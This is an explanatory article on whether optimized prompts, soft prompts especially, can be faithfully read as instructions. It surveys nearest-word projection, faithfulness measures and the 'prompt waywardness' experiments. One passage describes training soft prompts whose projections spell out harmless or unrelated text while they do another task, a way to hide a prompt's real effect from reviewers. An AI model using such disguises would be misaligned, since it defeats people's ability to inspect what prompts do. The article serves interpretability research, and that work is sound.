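# Can optimized prompts be faithfully interpreted as carrying a particular instruction?

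## What is an optimized prompt?

A prompt is the text given to a language model, such as an instruction, a question, or a few solved examples. Usually a person writes it. An optimized prompt is one that a training or search procedure finds and keeps because it makes the model behave in a desired way, regardless of what it means to a reader.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) give a typical example in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. They placed 20 vectors (lists of numbers) in front of each input to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They trained only the numbers in these vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed, on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". After training, the same 20 vectors go in front of any new review, and the model classifies it. Such prompts work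 well even on small, old models. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured 92.4% accuracy on SST-2 with GPT-2 Large.

Nobody wrote an instruction for those 20 vectors, but they do a job that a written instruction could also do. It is unclear which instruction they carry, if any. The obvious guess, "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", comes from the training data rather than from the vectors themselves. High accuracy on film reviews is consistent with that instruction, but also with a narrower one, like "answer with one of these two words", or with an effect on the model's output that has no good English rendering.

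### Tokens, embeddings and layers

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Meta's models. Each token has an embedding, which is its row of numbers in the model's embedding table. In the eight-billion-weight model, an embedding is 4,096 numbers long. The model learned the table during its original training, along with all its other weights.

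The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in this model). Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. Each layer's output vectors are called hidden activations, or "hidden representations" in some papers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the full construction.

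The layers accept any vector of the right length, whether or not it is a row of the embedding table. Ordinary text can supply only 128,000 different vectors at a given position, but the space of possible vectors is continuous, and almost all of it corresponds to no token.

### Soft prompts: training the vectors themselves

A soft prompt makes use of that empty space. The standard recipe, prompt tuning, comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Let P be the trained vectors, xᵢ the embedded text of a training example, yᵢ the right answer to it, and θ the weights of the model. The model receives P and xᵢ as one sequence, [P; xᵢ], and training minimizes the loss

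L(P) = −Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | [P; xᵢ]; θ)

The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the right answer is "positive", an example adds 0.69 to the sum when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, but 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to P would raise the loss fastest, and moves P a little in the opposite direction. It works backward through every layer of the model to get the gradient, but it updates only P and leaves the weights θ frozen.

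Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps, with 32 examples in each, on versions of Google's T5 model. At the largest size, 11 billion weights, the soft prompts matched the results of retraining the whole model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They also varied the number of vectors from 1 to 150. Going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains, and the largest model did well with a single vector. Unlike a sentence, a one-vector prompt has no word order, so any instruction it carries must fit into one position.

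The loss depends only on how well P produces right answers and contains no term for readability. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) point out in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* that no explicit constraint in training ties the vectors to natural language. Khashabi and colleagues also note that different random starting points lead to different vectors, so two soft prompts can do the same job with quite different numbers.

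The vectors are also rarely the model's only input. Ramati and colleagues, whose training settings Kongsomjit's group reused for film reviews, put the soft prompt first, then the word "Text:", the review, and "Label:". Those two words already suggest that a classification should follow. Some of what looks like the content of the soft prompt may therefore come from the ordinary words next to it.

A closely related method, prefix tuning, adds trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Xiao and Zhu calculate its number of trained parameters by multiplying layers, vectors and width, which gives about 2.6 million for 20 vectors in the Llama model. "Soft prompt" here means trained vectors added only at the input, unless prefix tuning is named.

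### Hard prompts: searching over tokens

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, so anyone can read it as text, though the text may not explain much. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for tokens that would make RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, classify film reviews as positive or negative. The best template they found was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and then the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the SST-2 test set, compared with 85.2% for their handwritten template, "this movie was" followed by a blank.

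That comparison somewhat favors the gibberish, because the automatic method also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative, while the handwritten version used only "fantastic" and "terrible". An illustration of the method includes "marvelous" on its positive list, but also "Cris" and "philanthrop". Part of the six-point gap could come from those lists rather than from the five odd tokens.

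Gradient descent cannot find such a prompt directly. As *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) explains, a prompt of this kind is a discrete string, and there is no such thing as moving a token slightly toward another token. One could try all 128,000 tokens of a Llama-sized vocabulary at a position and run the model each time, but that is far too slow to repeat for thousands of steps. AutoPrompt uses the gradient as a cheap forecast instead:

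1. Run the model on a batch of examples with the current prompt, and compute the gradient g of the log-probability of the right answers with respect to the embedding at one prompt position.
2. Score every token w in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding with g. Replacing the old embedding e by e_w should change the log-probability by roughly (e_w − e)·g, and since e·g is the same for every candidate, ranking by e_w·g is enough.
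3. Take the k best-scoring tokens (10 or 100 in the film-review experiments), try each one in the actual model on a separate batch, and keep the best.
4. Repeat, and at the end return the prompt that did best on held-out examples.

The forecast is a straight-line approximation that is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the candidates need a real test in step 3. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a later method in this family, best known from work on adversarial inputs. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it as starting from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length, using the gradient to list promising replacements at every position, testing them, and keeping the new prompt with the lowest loss.

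Neither search favors grammatical or meaningful text. A token stays because swapping it in helped, given the other tokens in place at the time.

### Hard prompts in plain English

The last kind of optimized prompt is also made of tokens, but a language model writes it, so it is readable prose. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model look at examples from the task, criticize the current prompt, and edit the prompt to address the criticism. The "gradient" in the title is this written criticism and involves no calculus.

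*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent system, built for programs that chain several model calls together. It revises prompts without changing the model's weights. At each step, GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and collects a score along with any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads the prompt, the record of the attempt, the score and the feedback, and proposes a revised instruction. If the revision scores better on the batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA measures it on a larger set of examples. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from among those that did best on at least one example, so that the search does not get stuck revising versions of one prompt. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

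One of their cases is a system that answers questions by searching twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually covers only one side of the question and warns against rephrasing the original question. In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the second search should look for the population of the Madeira archipelago.

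The prompt GEPA produced reads like advice from a careful colleague. GEPA scored the prompt as a whole and kept it because it raised the score. It had no step for checking which sentences contributed to the improvement, or whether they helped because the model understood them. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model follows the advice, or that following it improves performance.

### How much fits into 20 positions

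A soft prompt could hold far more information than a hard prompt of the same length. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 81,920 trained numbers, equal to about a thousandth of one percent of the model's weights. At 16 bits per number, it takes up about 1.3 million bits. A hard prompt of 20 tokens is 20 choices from a list of 128,000. This allows around 10 to the power 102 possible prompts, but each choice carries only about 17 bits, so the whole prompt fits into about 340 bits. An ordinary text would need about 77,000 tokens to match the soft prompt's size in bits.

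A soft prompt's storage size is only an upper limit on the information it carries. Answering a two-way sorting task correctly surely does not take a million bits, and Lester and colleagues suspected excess capacity when several vectors in their 100-vector prompts had the same nearest word. But a one-line English description of a soft prompt leaves out nearly all of its numbers, so anyone who interprets the prompt this way has to show that the omitted numbers do not affect the model's behavior.

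### Why anyone wants to read them

These methods began as separate lines of work. AutoPrompt appeared in 2020, when models followed plain instructions poorly and a machine-found string was often better at drawing out the knowledge stored in them. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning followed in 2021 as substitutes for retraining that needed fewer resources, and GCG and the first systems that edit prompts in words came in 2023. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) observes that by then the original reason for unreadable strings had largely gone, because models had become much better at handling ordinary language. Researchers kept studying the strings to understand the models themselves.

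Soft prompts have stayed in use. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* announced public code for training them, and Kongsomjit and colleagues list recent applications from text classification to drug discovery. With soft prompts, one model can serve many tasks, using a small file of vectors for each. The file is normally useless with any other model, so an accurate description in words would be useful, even if only for moving the task to another model. Unreadable strings transfer between models to some degree, so they are easier to reuse, but this doesn't make them easier to understand.

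People also sell prompts, and anyone who buys or has to approve one would like to know what it does beyond the advertised task. Testing a prompt on film reviews will not show how it behaves on other inputs, but reading it might, if the reader interprets it correctly. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a malicious soft prompt could hide behind a harmless-looking interpretation. They were able to train soft prompts that solved one task while the nearest words spelled out the text of another.

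Optimized prompts can also be used to study models, which was the original purpose of AutoPrompt. On a test of factual recall, Shin and colleagues got the right answer as the model's top prediction 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. They argued that prompting gives a lower bound on how much knowledge a model contains. This holds only if the prompt draws out knowledge already in the model rather than adding it. They raised the same concern about probes, the small classifiers that other researchers train on a model's activations. A probe has learned parameters of its own, so its success may come from what it learned in training rather than from knowledge in the model. A soft prompt with 81,920 trained numbers is open to the same objection.

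## What would make an interpretation of a prompt faithful?

The claim that a prompt means "decide whether the review is positive" can be about text, behavior, or mechanism. As a claim about text, it means that the prompt, or some translation of it into words, reads as that instruction. As a claim about behavior, it means that the model gives the same answers with the prompt as it would with the instruction. As a claim about mechanism, it means that the prompt sets off the same processing inside the model as the words would. People rarely need to separate these claims for a handwritten prompt that works, but one can be true without the others when the prompt is optimized. It is then easy to report evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

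### Reading, behaving and working as an instruction

A text can read as an instruction that the model is not carrying out. In an example from Khashabi and colleagues, the words nearest to a soft prompt form an instruction to flip a review's sentiment, but the prompt makes the model classify the sentiment.

A prompt can also produce the right behavior without reading like the instruction or having the same effect inside the model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, asked two small models from Meta's OPT family for facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. In the larger model, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name worked better than "belongs to the continent of". They then recorded which units switched on in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one position at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in these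 units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type (handwritten, searched tokens or trained vectors) and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

The comparison is weakened a little by a difference in performance. In the smaller model, accuracy was 29.5% for handwritten prompts and 54.9% for trained vectors. But differences in the answers don't seem to explain the low overlap in active units. Between types, this overlap barely predicted whether two prompts would give the same answer (correlations from −0.04 to 0.13), while within a type it predicted this fairly well (0.53 to 0.66).

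The mechanism for a task can be partly present even when the model doesn't perform that task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The outputs of some heads, converted into vocabulary words, name the task, such as "cities" for a question about a capital or "opposite" for a question about antonyms. In one test, the model saw the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and had to complete "Bluesmobile". It answered with a country, America, instead of the producer, Dodge. Ambiguous prompts like this one activated the heads for the producer task less than clear prompts did, and the heads for the country task more. In a related experiment, boosting the heads for the intended task corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts it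 had failed.

Models can also process unreadable text in some of the same ways as readable text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of sentences that models could translate back into the originals. Deleting a token that came from the original sentence usually changed the model's final activations more than deleting a filler token. When a question about the sentence followed, the activations for the garbled version moved closer to those for the readable one. But the search started from the shuffled words of the original and did much worse without them, so these strings are more like scrambled English than a foreign code.

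A model's inner workings can differ a lot even between two ordinary ways of setting the same task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared written instructions ("Map a country to its capital city") with solved examples (Japan, Tokyo). For each style, they picked the 20 attention heads that did most to produce the right answer. The two lists shared only 4 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in a smaller model. Yang and colleagues found 73% overlap in the same 8B model, but they picked heads whose output contained a word describing the task. A claim that a prompt "works like" an instruction therefore means little until someone specifies which components count and how much two normal wordings of the instruction would differ. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared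 soft prompts with instructions and examples, and found that soft prompts acted mostly in later layers than the other two did, with comparable or better accuracy.

### Faithful and readable are different properties

Earlier research on explaining models also confused plausibility with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, not whether it is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

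Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns mechanism, which is a very demanding standard for optimized prompts. Under a more practical, behavioral standard, an interpretation is faithful if it matches what the prompt makes the model do, including on inputs where rival interpretations predict something else. This keeps the most usable part of their account, that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Matching the model's decisions is weaker evidence that an interpretation is faithful in their sense. They found that many tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and the OPT results suggest that this assumption fails for prompts, so an interpretation that meets the behavioral standard may still be wrong about the mechanism.

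Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no interpretation to be perfectly faithful, because any interpretation simplifies. They ask researchers to assess faithfulness by degree and state the tasks and inputs on which it holds, but there is no agreed scale for doing so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on attempts to make models' written reasoning more faithful. Gains on tests that edit the reasoning, for example by paraphrasing it, did not consistently carry over to a test of what the paper calls parametric faithfulness.

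*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to prompts, using the term "scrutability" for readability. It proposes three measures of faithfulness, each comparing a soft prompt with its nearest-word projection, the text made by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Smaller values mean greater faithfulness.

- The distance differential is (1/L) Σᵢ min_w D(e_w, Pᵢ)². For each of the L trained vectors Pᵢ, it takes the squared distance D² to the nearest token embedding e_w, and averages the results.
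- The output differential is the average squared difference between the scores that the model gives each vocabulary token under the soft prompt and under the projection, before it turns those scores into probabilities.
- The performance differential is the absolute difference in a task score, such as accuracy, between the soft prompt and the projection.

Distance is the least trustworthy of these measures, since the soft prompts of Khashabi's group lay close to an unrelated text and still did their own task. Performance is more relevant but coarse, because two prompts with 80% accuracy can fail on different reviews. The performance lost by replacing a prompt with its interpretation can be small. In a model that handles images and text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) replaced trained vectors with their nearest words or image patches and kept most of the improvement.

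All three measures are zero for any hard prompt, because a hard prompt is its own projection. By this standard a string of gibberish is perfectly faithful, though nobody could say what instruction it carries. Patel's group therefore needed scrutability as a separate requirement.

### Rewarding a prompt for being readable

To see whether a prompt could have both properties, Patel and colleagues used RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network, attached to a frozen language model, to write hard prompts. The usual reward is accuracy on the task, here SST-2 with DistilGPT2 as the classifier. They added a reward for low perplexity, calculated with the larger GPT2-XL:

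perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σᵢ log Pr(Pᵢ | P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is low when GPT2-XL assigns a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. The hope was that predictable text would also be readable.

| Length | Reward | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | accuracy | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 tokens | accuracy and low perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
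| 5 tokens | low perplexity | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 tokens | accuracy | 0.78 | Platform Offline Remote Student … |
| 15 tokens | accuracy and low perplexity | 0.69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |
| 15 tokens | low perplexity | 0.50 | Options Info Info Info … |

The extra reward lowered accuracy by about ten points and barely improved readability. The words became more common, but none of the prompts mentions films, reviews or opinions. With perplexity as the only reward, accuracy fell to chance and the prompts were still not sentences. Repetition is probably an easy way to increase the reward, since a language model assigns "Manager" a higher probability after it has just appeared several times.

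Patel's group consider two explanations. Perplexity may be a poor proxy for readability, or soft prompts may be impossible to interpret meaningfully as prompts. The repeated words suggest the first explanation is right. Their experiments left the second largely untested, because RLPrompt produces ordinary tokens. The group also tried PEZ, which trains vectors but projects them onto real tokens at each step. On a different task, PEZ did no better than no prompt, so they never added the readability reward to it. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the work as evidence of a trade-off between performance and interpretability in soft prompts, but the film-review experiment is not enough to support that claim.

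Whether a readable prompt can perform well also depends on the model. DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and models of that generation follow plain instructions poorly, so there may have been no readable five-token prompt with an accuracy of 0.81. GEPA's page of English advice raised scores on newer models, so readability and performance do not always conflict.

### Comparing whole distributions

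Accuracy looks only at the model's top answer. Averaging squared differences in scores has the opposite fault: it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including thousands that the model would never produce. KL divergence avoids both problems by comparing the probabilities of outputs and giving more weight to the likely ones. *Prompts have evil twins* uses it to compare a reference prompt p\* with a candidate p. Written as a sum over all possible outputs d, it is

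KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ_d Pr(d | p\*) · log [Pr(d | p\*) / Pr(d | p)]

Suppose the only possible outputs are "positive" and "negative". For a certain review, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 under the soft prompt and 0.6 under a written description of it. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

Both prompts lead to the answer "positive", so comparing their accuracy would show no difference. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and using the description as the reference gives 0.31.

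There are too many possible longer outputs to list, so *Prompts have evil twins* estimates the divergence by sampling outputs under p\* and averaging each one's log-probability under p\* minus its log-probability under p. When the prompt is prepended to many different inputs, one also has to average over those inputs, and the result holds only for inputs of that kind.

A low KL divergence is good evidence that two prompts produce similar behavior, but it doesn't indicate whether either is readable. Evil twins, which are unreadable strings optimized to imitate a readable prompt, can have a lower divergence from that prompt than an English paraphrase does. A high divergence is also hard to interpret, because a description can get the task right and still change the length or tone of the answers, which KL divergence counts as a difference.

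### When two instructions fit the same behavior

Suppose someone has trained a soft prompt on film reviews and proposes two interpretations. Instruction A is "Judge the reviewer's overall opinion", and instruction B is "Judge the last sentence of the review". The last sentence of most reviews reflects the reviewer's overall opinion, so A and B give the same label for 950 of 1,000 test reviews. The invented counts below show how often the model's label matches the one each instruction gives.

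| Reviews | Number | Model matches A | Model matches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B give the same label | 950 | 895 | 895 |
| A and B give different labels | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 900 |

Overall, A matches 94% of the labels and B matches 90%. Someone who had thought only of B would probably have been satisfied with 90%. The 50 reviews on which the instructions differ show that A is the better interpretation, because the model's labels match A on 45 of them. If the model were choosing between the two at random, it would match A on 45 or more about twice in a billion tries.

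A could still be wrong, because the model departs from both instructions on 55 of the other 950 reviews, and a third instruction might account for those. If A and B had agreed on all 1,000 reviews, no analysis of that test set could have distinguished them, and someone would have had to write new reviews with misleading endings to do so.

Real models with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. They retrained the model's weights rather than a prompt, but the difficulty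 is the same, because the ordinary test had too few cases where a shortcut and the real task give different answers.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) argue theoretically that outputs should be enough to identify the prompt that produced them. They prove that if a model produces data under some written prompt, no other prompt makes the data as probable on average, given mild conditions on the model's weights. This is because any other prompt gives a different distribution, so the KL divergence between the two is above zero. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered samples and the same model throughout. It also assumes that a written prompt produced the data, which isn't true of a soft prompt trained on labelled reviews.

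Their experiments show that, in practice, a search can lower the loss without finding the instruction. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and looked for prompts that made those numbers probable. The average loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the original one. The search method GCG found a gibberish prompt with a loss of 0.470, nearly half the reduction the original prompt achieved. But when asked for its favorite animal, the model named the right one 7% of the time with the gibberish prompt and 98% of the time with the original.

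### Tests that an attribution should pass

The most direct check is the substitution test, which replaces the optimized prompt with its description, keeps the model and inputs the same, and measures how much of the original behavior the description reproduces. The test needs a baseline, such as no prompt or an unrelated sentence of similar length, because a model may do part of the task without any instruction. If the description fails the test on a weak model, either the description is inaccurate or the model may be unable to follow it.

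A description should also predict the model's outputs better than plausible alternatives do on inputs where their predictions differ, like the 50 reviews above. Researchers should list these alternatives, including dull ones like "answer with one of these two words", and find or write such inputs, ideally before seeing the model's answers. No list of alternatives is complete, so passing this test only shows that an interpretation is better than the alternatives someone thought of.

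Testing a prompt on new inputs shows whether its description holds beyond the data used to produce it. If a soft prompt carries the instruction "decide whether the review is positive", it should work on restaurant reviews as well as film reviews. If it works only on film reviews, a narrower description would be more accurate. The question about favorite animals was such a test, and it revealed problems with prompts that had seemed partly right from their numerical results.

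Finally, one can retrain the prompt from other random starting points and interpret each result independently. If the descriptions agree, they are less likely to be an accident of one run. Hu's group ran their method, which asks the model to put a trained soft prompt into words, five times on each of four sets of number sequences, and 18 of the 20 resulting prompts named the right animal. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two prompts with the same accuracy may carry different instructions. McCoy's 100 versions of BERT would have looked interchangeable on the ordinary test, so one has to test each retrained prompt separately on the discriminating inputs.

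## Can the words nearest to a soft prompt be trusted?

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is nearest-word projection, which replaces each trained vector with the closest token. It needs only the embedding table. It also seems natural, since soft prompts occupy positions where words normally go. GPT-2 picks its next token in much the same way, by comparing its final vector with the embedding of every token.

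Researchers measure "nearest" in different ways. Khashabi and colleagues, whose experiments are still the main evidence against trusting the nearest words, choose the token w with the largest dot product e_w · Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the trained vector and e_w is the token's embedding. Lester and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after both vectors are scaled to length one. Patel and colleagues also allow straight-line distance. These measures can disagree because the dot product favors tokens with long embeddings.

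### A model with two words

A made-up model with two-number embeddings shows how the projection can go wrong. Let "good" be (1, 0) and "bad" be (0, 1). Suppose a later layer computes a score by subtracting the first number from twice the second, and the rest of the model reacts to the score's sign. The score is −1 for "good" and 2 for "bad".

Suppose training produces the vector (0.6, 0.5). Its dot product is 0.6 with "good" and 0.5 with "bad", so it projects to "good". Straight-line distance gives the same answer (0.64 against 0.78). But its score is −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4, which is on the same side as "bad", so the model responds as it would to "bad".

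The vector (0.6, 0.5) is one of many that project to one word and act like the other. The projection switches from "good" to "bad" where the two numbers are equal, but the score changes sign where the second number is half the first, so every vector with positive numbers between those two lines has this mismatch. The lines would coincide if the layer gave the two numbers equal and opposite weights, but training a language model doesn't push its layers toward weights that match the projection.

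Adding a third word, "film", at (2, 2) would change the projection again but leave the score at 0.4. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.5) is 2.2, which makes "film" the nearest word by dot product, although "good" is still the nearest by straight-line distance.

### Training a prompt to project onto the wrong text

In a real model, it is less obvious that such vectors exist for a whole sentence and a useful task. Khashabi and colleagues propose that they always do, which they call the prompt waywardness hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every combination of model, task and prompt length has a small gap Δ that applies to all texts of that length, even those that are irrelevant to the task or contradict it. For each text, some soft prompt projects exactly onto it and comes within Δ of the loss of the best soft prompt of the same length. The hypothesis doesn't put a number on Δ, so the experiments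 can only estimate the gap for particular texts and tasks.

To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss(P) + γ · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ − e_tᵢ‖²

Here t₁, …, tₙ are the tokens of the chosen text. The penalty is the average squared distance between each trained vector and the embedding of the token it should project onto. They settled on a weight γ of 0.01. At that weight, an average squared distance of 10 adds 0.1 to the loss, about as much as an example where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning. Accuracy is poor when γ is very large, where the vectors may end up exactly on the embeddings and make the soft prompt identical to the chosen text.

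They trained the prompts on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, for five classification tasks. Two tasks classified film reviews, using two labels (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The others sorted news by topic (AGNews), separated subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and identified the type of answer a question calls for (TREC). They picked 62 target texts unrelated to any of these tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each pairing of task and target text, they trained prompts of the same length with and without the penalty, using three random seeds. All training started from the embeddings of the target text.

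They then measured how many words the projection shared with the chosen text, using an F1 score that ignores punctuation, articles and word endings. A score of 94% or more usually means one word is wrong. The table also includes a control experiment in which the chosen texts were correct definitions of the task. Each pair of accuracies lists the one without the penalty first.

| Task | Accuracy, irrelevant texts (%) | Word overlap (%) | Accuracy, true definitions (%) | Word overlap (%) |
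|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 91.9 | 98.1 | 91.9 → 90.9 | 98.5 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 → 49.3 | 94.2 | 51.4 → 50.5 | 96.1 |
| AGNews | 88.1 → 87.3 | 97.4 | 91.8 → 90.4 | 95.7 |
| Subj | 90.5 → 89.2 | 95.9 | 89.8 → 85.6 | 100.0 |
| TREC | 88.0 → 86.0 | 86.1 | 88.6 → 88.1 | 99.3 |

On SST-2, forcing the prompt to project onto an irrelevant text lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and the projection matched the text almost perfectly. TREC was the outlier, with the largest relative loss in accuracy and only 86% overlap, perhaps because good prompts for it are hard to learn anyway. One AGNews prompt projected word for word onto an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and it classified news correctly 89.2% of the time. An SST-5 prompt projected onto a line of code that keeps a number within limits, and its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as the average without the penalty.

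Projections that narrowly miss their target text can reveal a little of the task. In a less exact version of the prompt that projected onto code, one word of the projection had changed to "terrible", one of the five SST-5 labels, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 52.0%. In another SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". A news prompt acquired the word "Category". But other stray words were "Messi" and "GoPro", and a reader who didn't already know the task couldn't tell which ones to take seriously.

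On all five tasks, accuracy fell more when the prompt projected onto an instruction for another task than when it projected onto a random sentence. The average relative loss was 2.2% for the instructions and 0.6% for the random sentences. This may mean that an instruction for another task interferes slightly, even in GPT-2. But the two sets of texts also differ in style, and both losses are small.

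### Prompt length and model size

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.03 increased overlap and reduced accuracy, as expected, but the trade-off was mild. On SST-2 and AGNews, overlap could get close to 100% while accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Prompt length mattered more. With four-token AGNews prompts, the overlap stayed below 60%, but at 14 tokens or more it was nearly complete, with little loss of accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a very short prompt isn't expressive enough to both do the task and stay near the text. Their hypothesis covers prompts of every length, but it has little support for the shortest ones. A better search might still find prompts that theirs missed.

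Larger models made it easier to build misleading prompts. On SST-2, the accuracy lost was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights), between 0.5% and 0.7% in the two middle sizes, and 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). These results cover one task and one family of models, the largest of which is small by current standards, but Lester and colleagues found a compatible pattern in T5. In the smaller versions, performance depended heavily on whether training started from random numbers, common words or the names of the labels. At 11 billion weights the differences disappeared, as we would expect if a large model has good soft prompts close to almost any starting point.

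### Does it help to be near the right text?

If the nearest words were related to a prompt's task, keeping the prompt near a correct description should reduce accuracy less than keeping it near an irrelevant one. Khashabi's group wrote five correct definitions for each task and repeated the training with them. The average relative loss in accuracy was about 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. They take this as further evidence that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved".

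That claim is too strong, because Subj accounts for more than half of the total loss near true definitions. Without Subj, the order reverses, with an average loss of about 1.0% near true definitions and 1.4% near irrelevant texts. With only five definitions per task, a few awkward wordings could produce a difference this large in either direction. The control does show that a correct text nearby gave no large advantage.

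GPT-2 follows plain instructions poorly, so it is also unclear how much advantage it could have shown. The control could give a different result in a model that can classify reviews when asked, because vectors that start at the words of the request already produce much of the desired behavior. Nobody seems to have run the control on such a model.

### Why one text can cover so many behaviors

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for waywardness. One is that each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Suppose the closest other word embedding to "good" is a distance d away. Any vector within d/2 of "good" is then closer to "good" than to any other word, since every other word is more than d/2 from that vector. In the two-word model, d is 1.41, so everything within 0.71 of "good" projects to "good", including (0.6, 0.5) at a distance of 0.64.

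That proof works for any true distance. The experiments use the dot product, which isn't a true distance, but a similar argument applies. If a vector has its largest dot product with "good", then so does every vector in the same direction, whatever its length, and so does every vector close enough to it.

The other reason is that a soft prompt enters before the first layer, and a deep stack of layers can turn small differences at the input into large differences at the output. Vectors that share a nearest word can therefore affect the model differently. In the two-word model, suppose the layer multiplies the second number by 20 instead of 2. The vector (1, 0.06) is 0.06 away from "good", but its score is then −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, on the side of "bad". The results by model size fit this explanation but don't isolate the effect of depth, because larger GPT-2 models have longer vectors as well as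 more layers.

Patel and colleagues also conjecture that a language model's behavior may change abruptly between token embeddings, because its original training uses only the embeddings of real tokens and never the points between them. The model is therefore never trained to treat a vector near "good" as roughly "good". This seems plausible, and it would make closeness an unreliable guide to meaning even in a model that processes every word in its vocabulary correctly.

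Khashabi and colleagues extend the argument from infinitely many vectors to almost any rule that assigns a token to each vector. The argument would also apply to full English descriptions, because there are far more possible vectors than descriptions. But one description can be accurate for infinitely many vectors if they all make the model do the same thing. The specific problem with nearest-word projection is that it uses only the embedding table and never runs the layers that determine what a vector does. The experiments therefore refute only this method of decoding. Other methods might still work, such as the trained translator that Kongsomjit and colleagues use to put soft prompts into words.

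### What happens when nobody steers the prompt

Khashabi's group built their prompts to mislead. They started training from the wrong text and used a penalty to keep the vectors close to it. Their experiments show that someone can deliberately create a misleading projection with little loss in task performance, but not that the projections of ordinary soft prompts mislead. Later papers tend to treat these as the same finding. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, cite the experiments as evidence that such projections are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task, without mentioning that the contradictions were deliberate.

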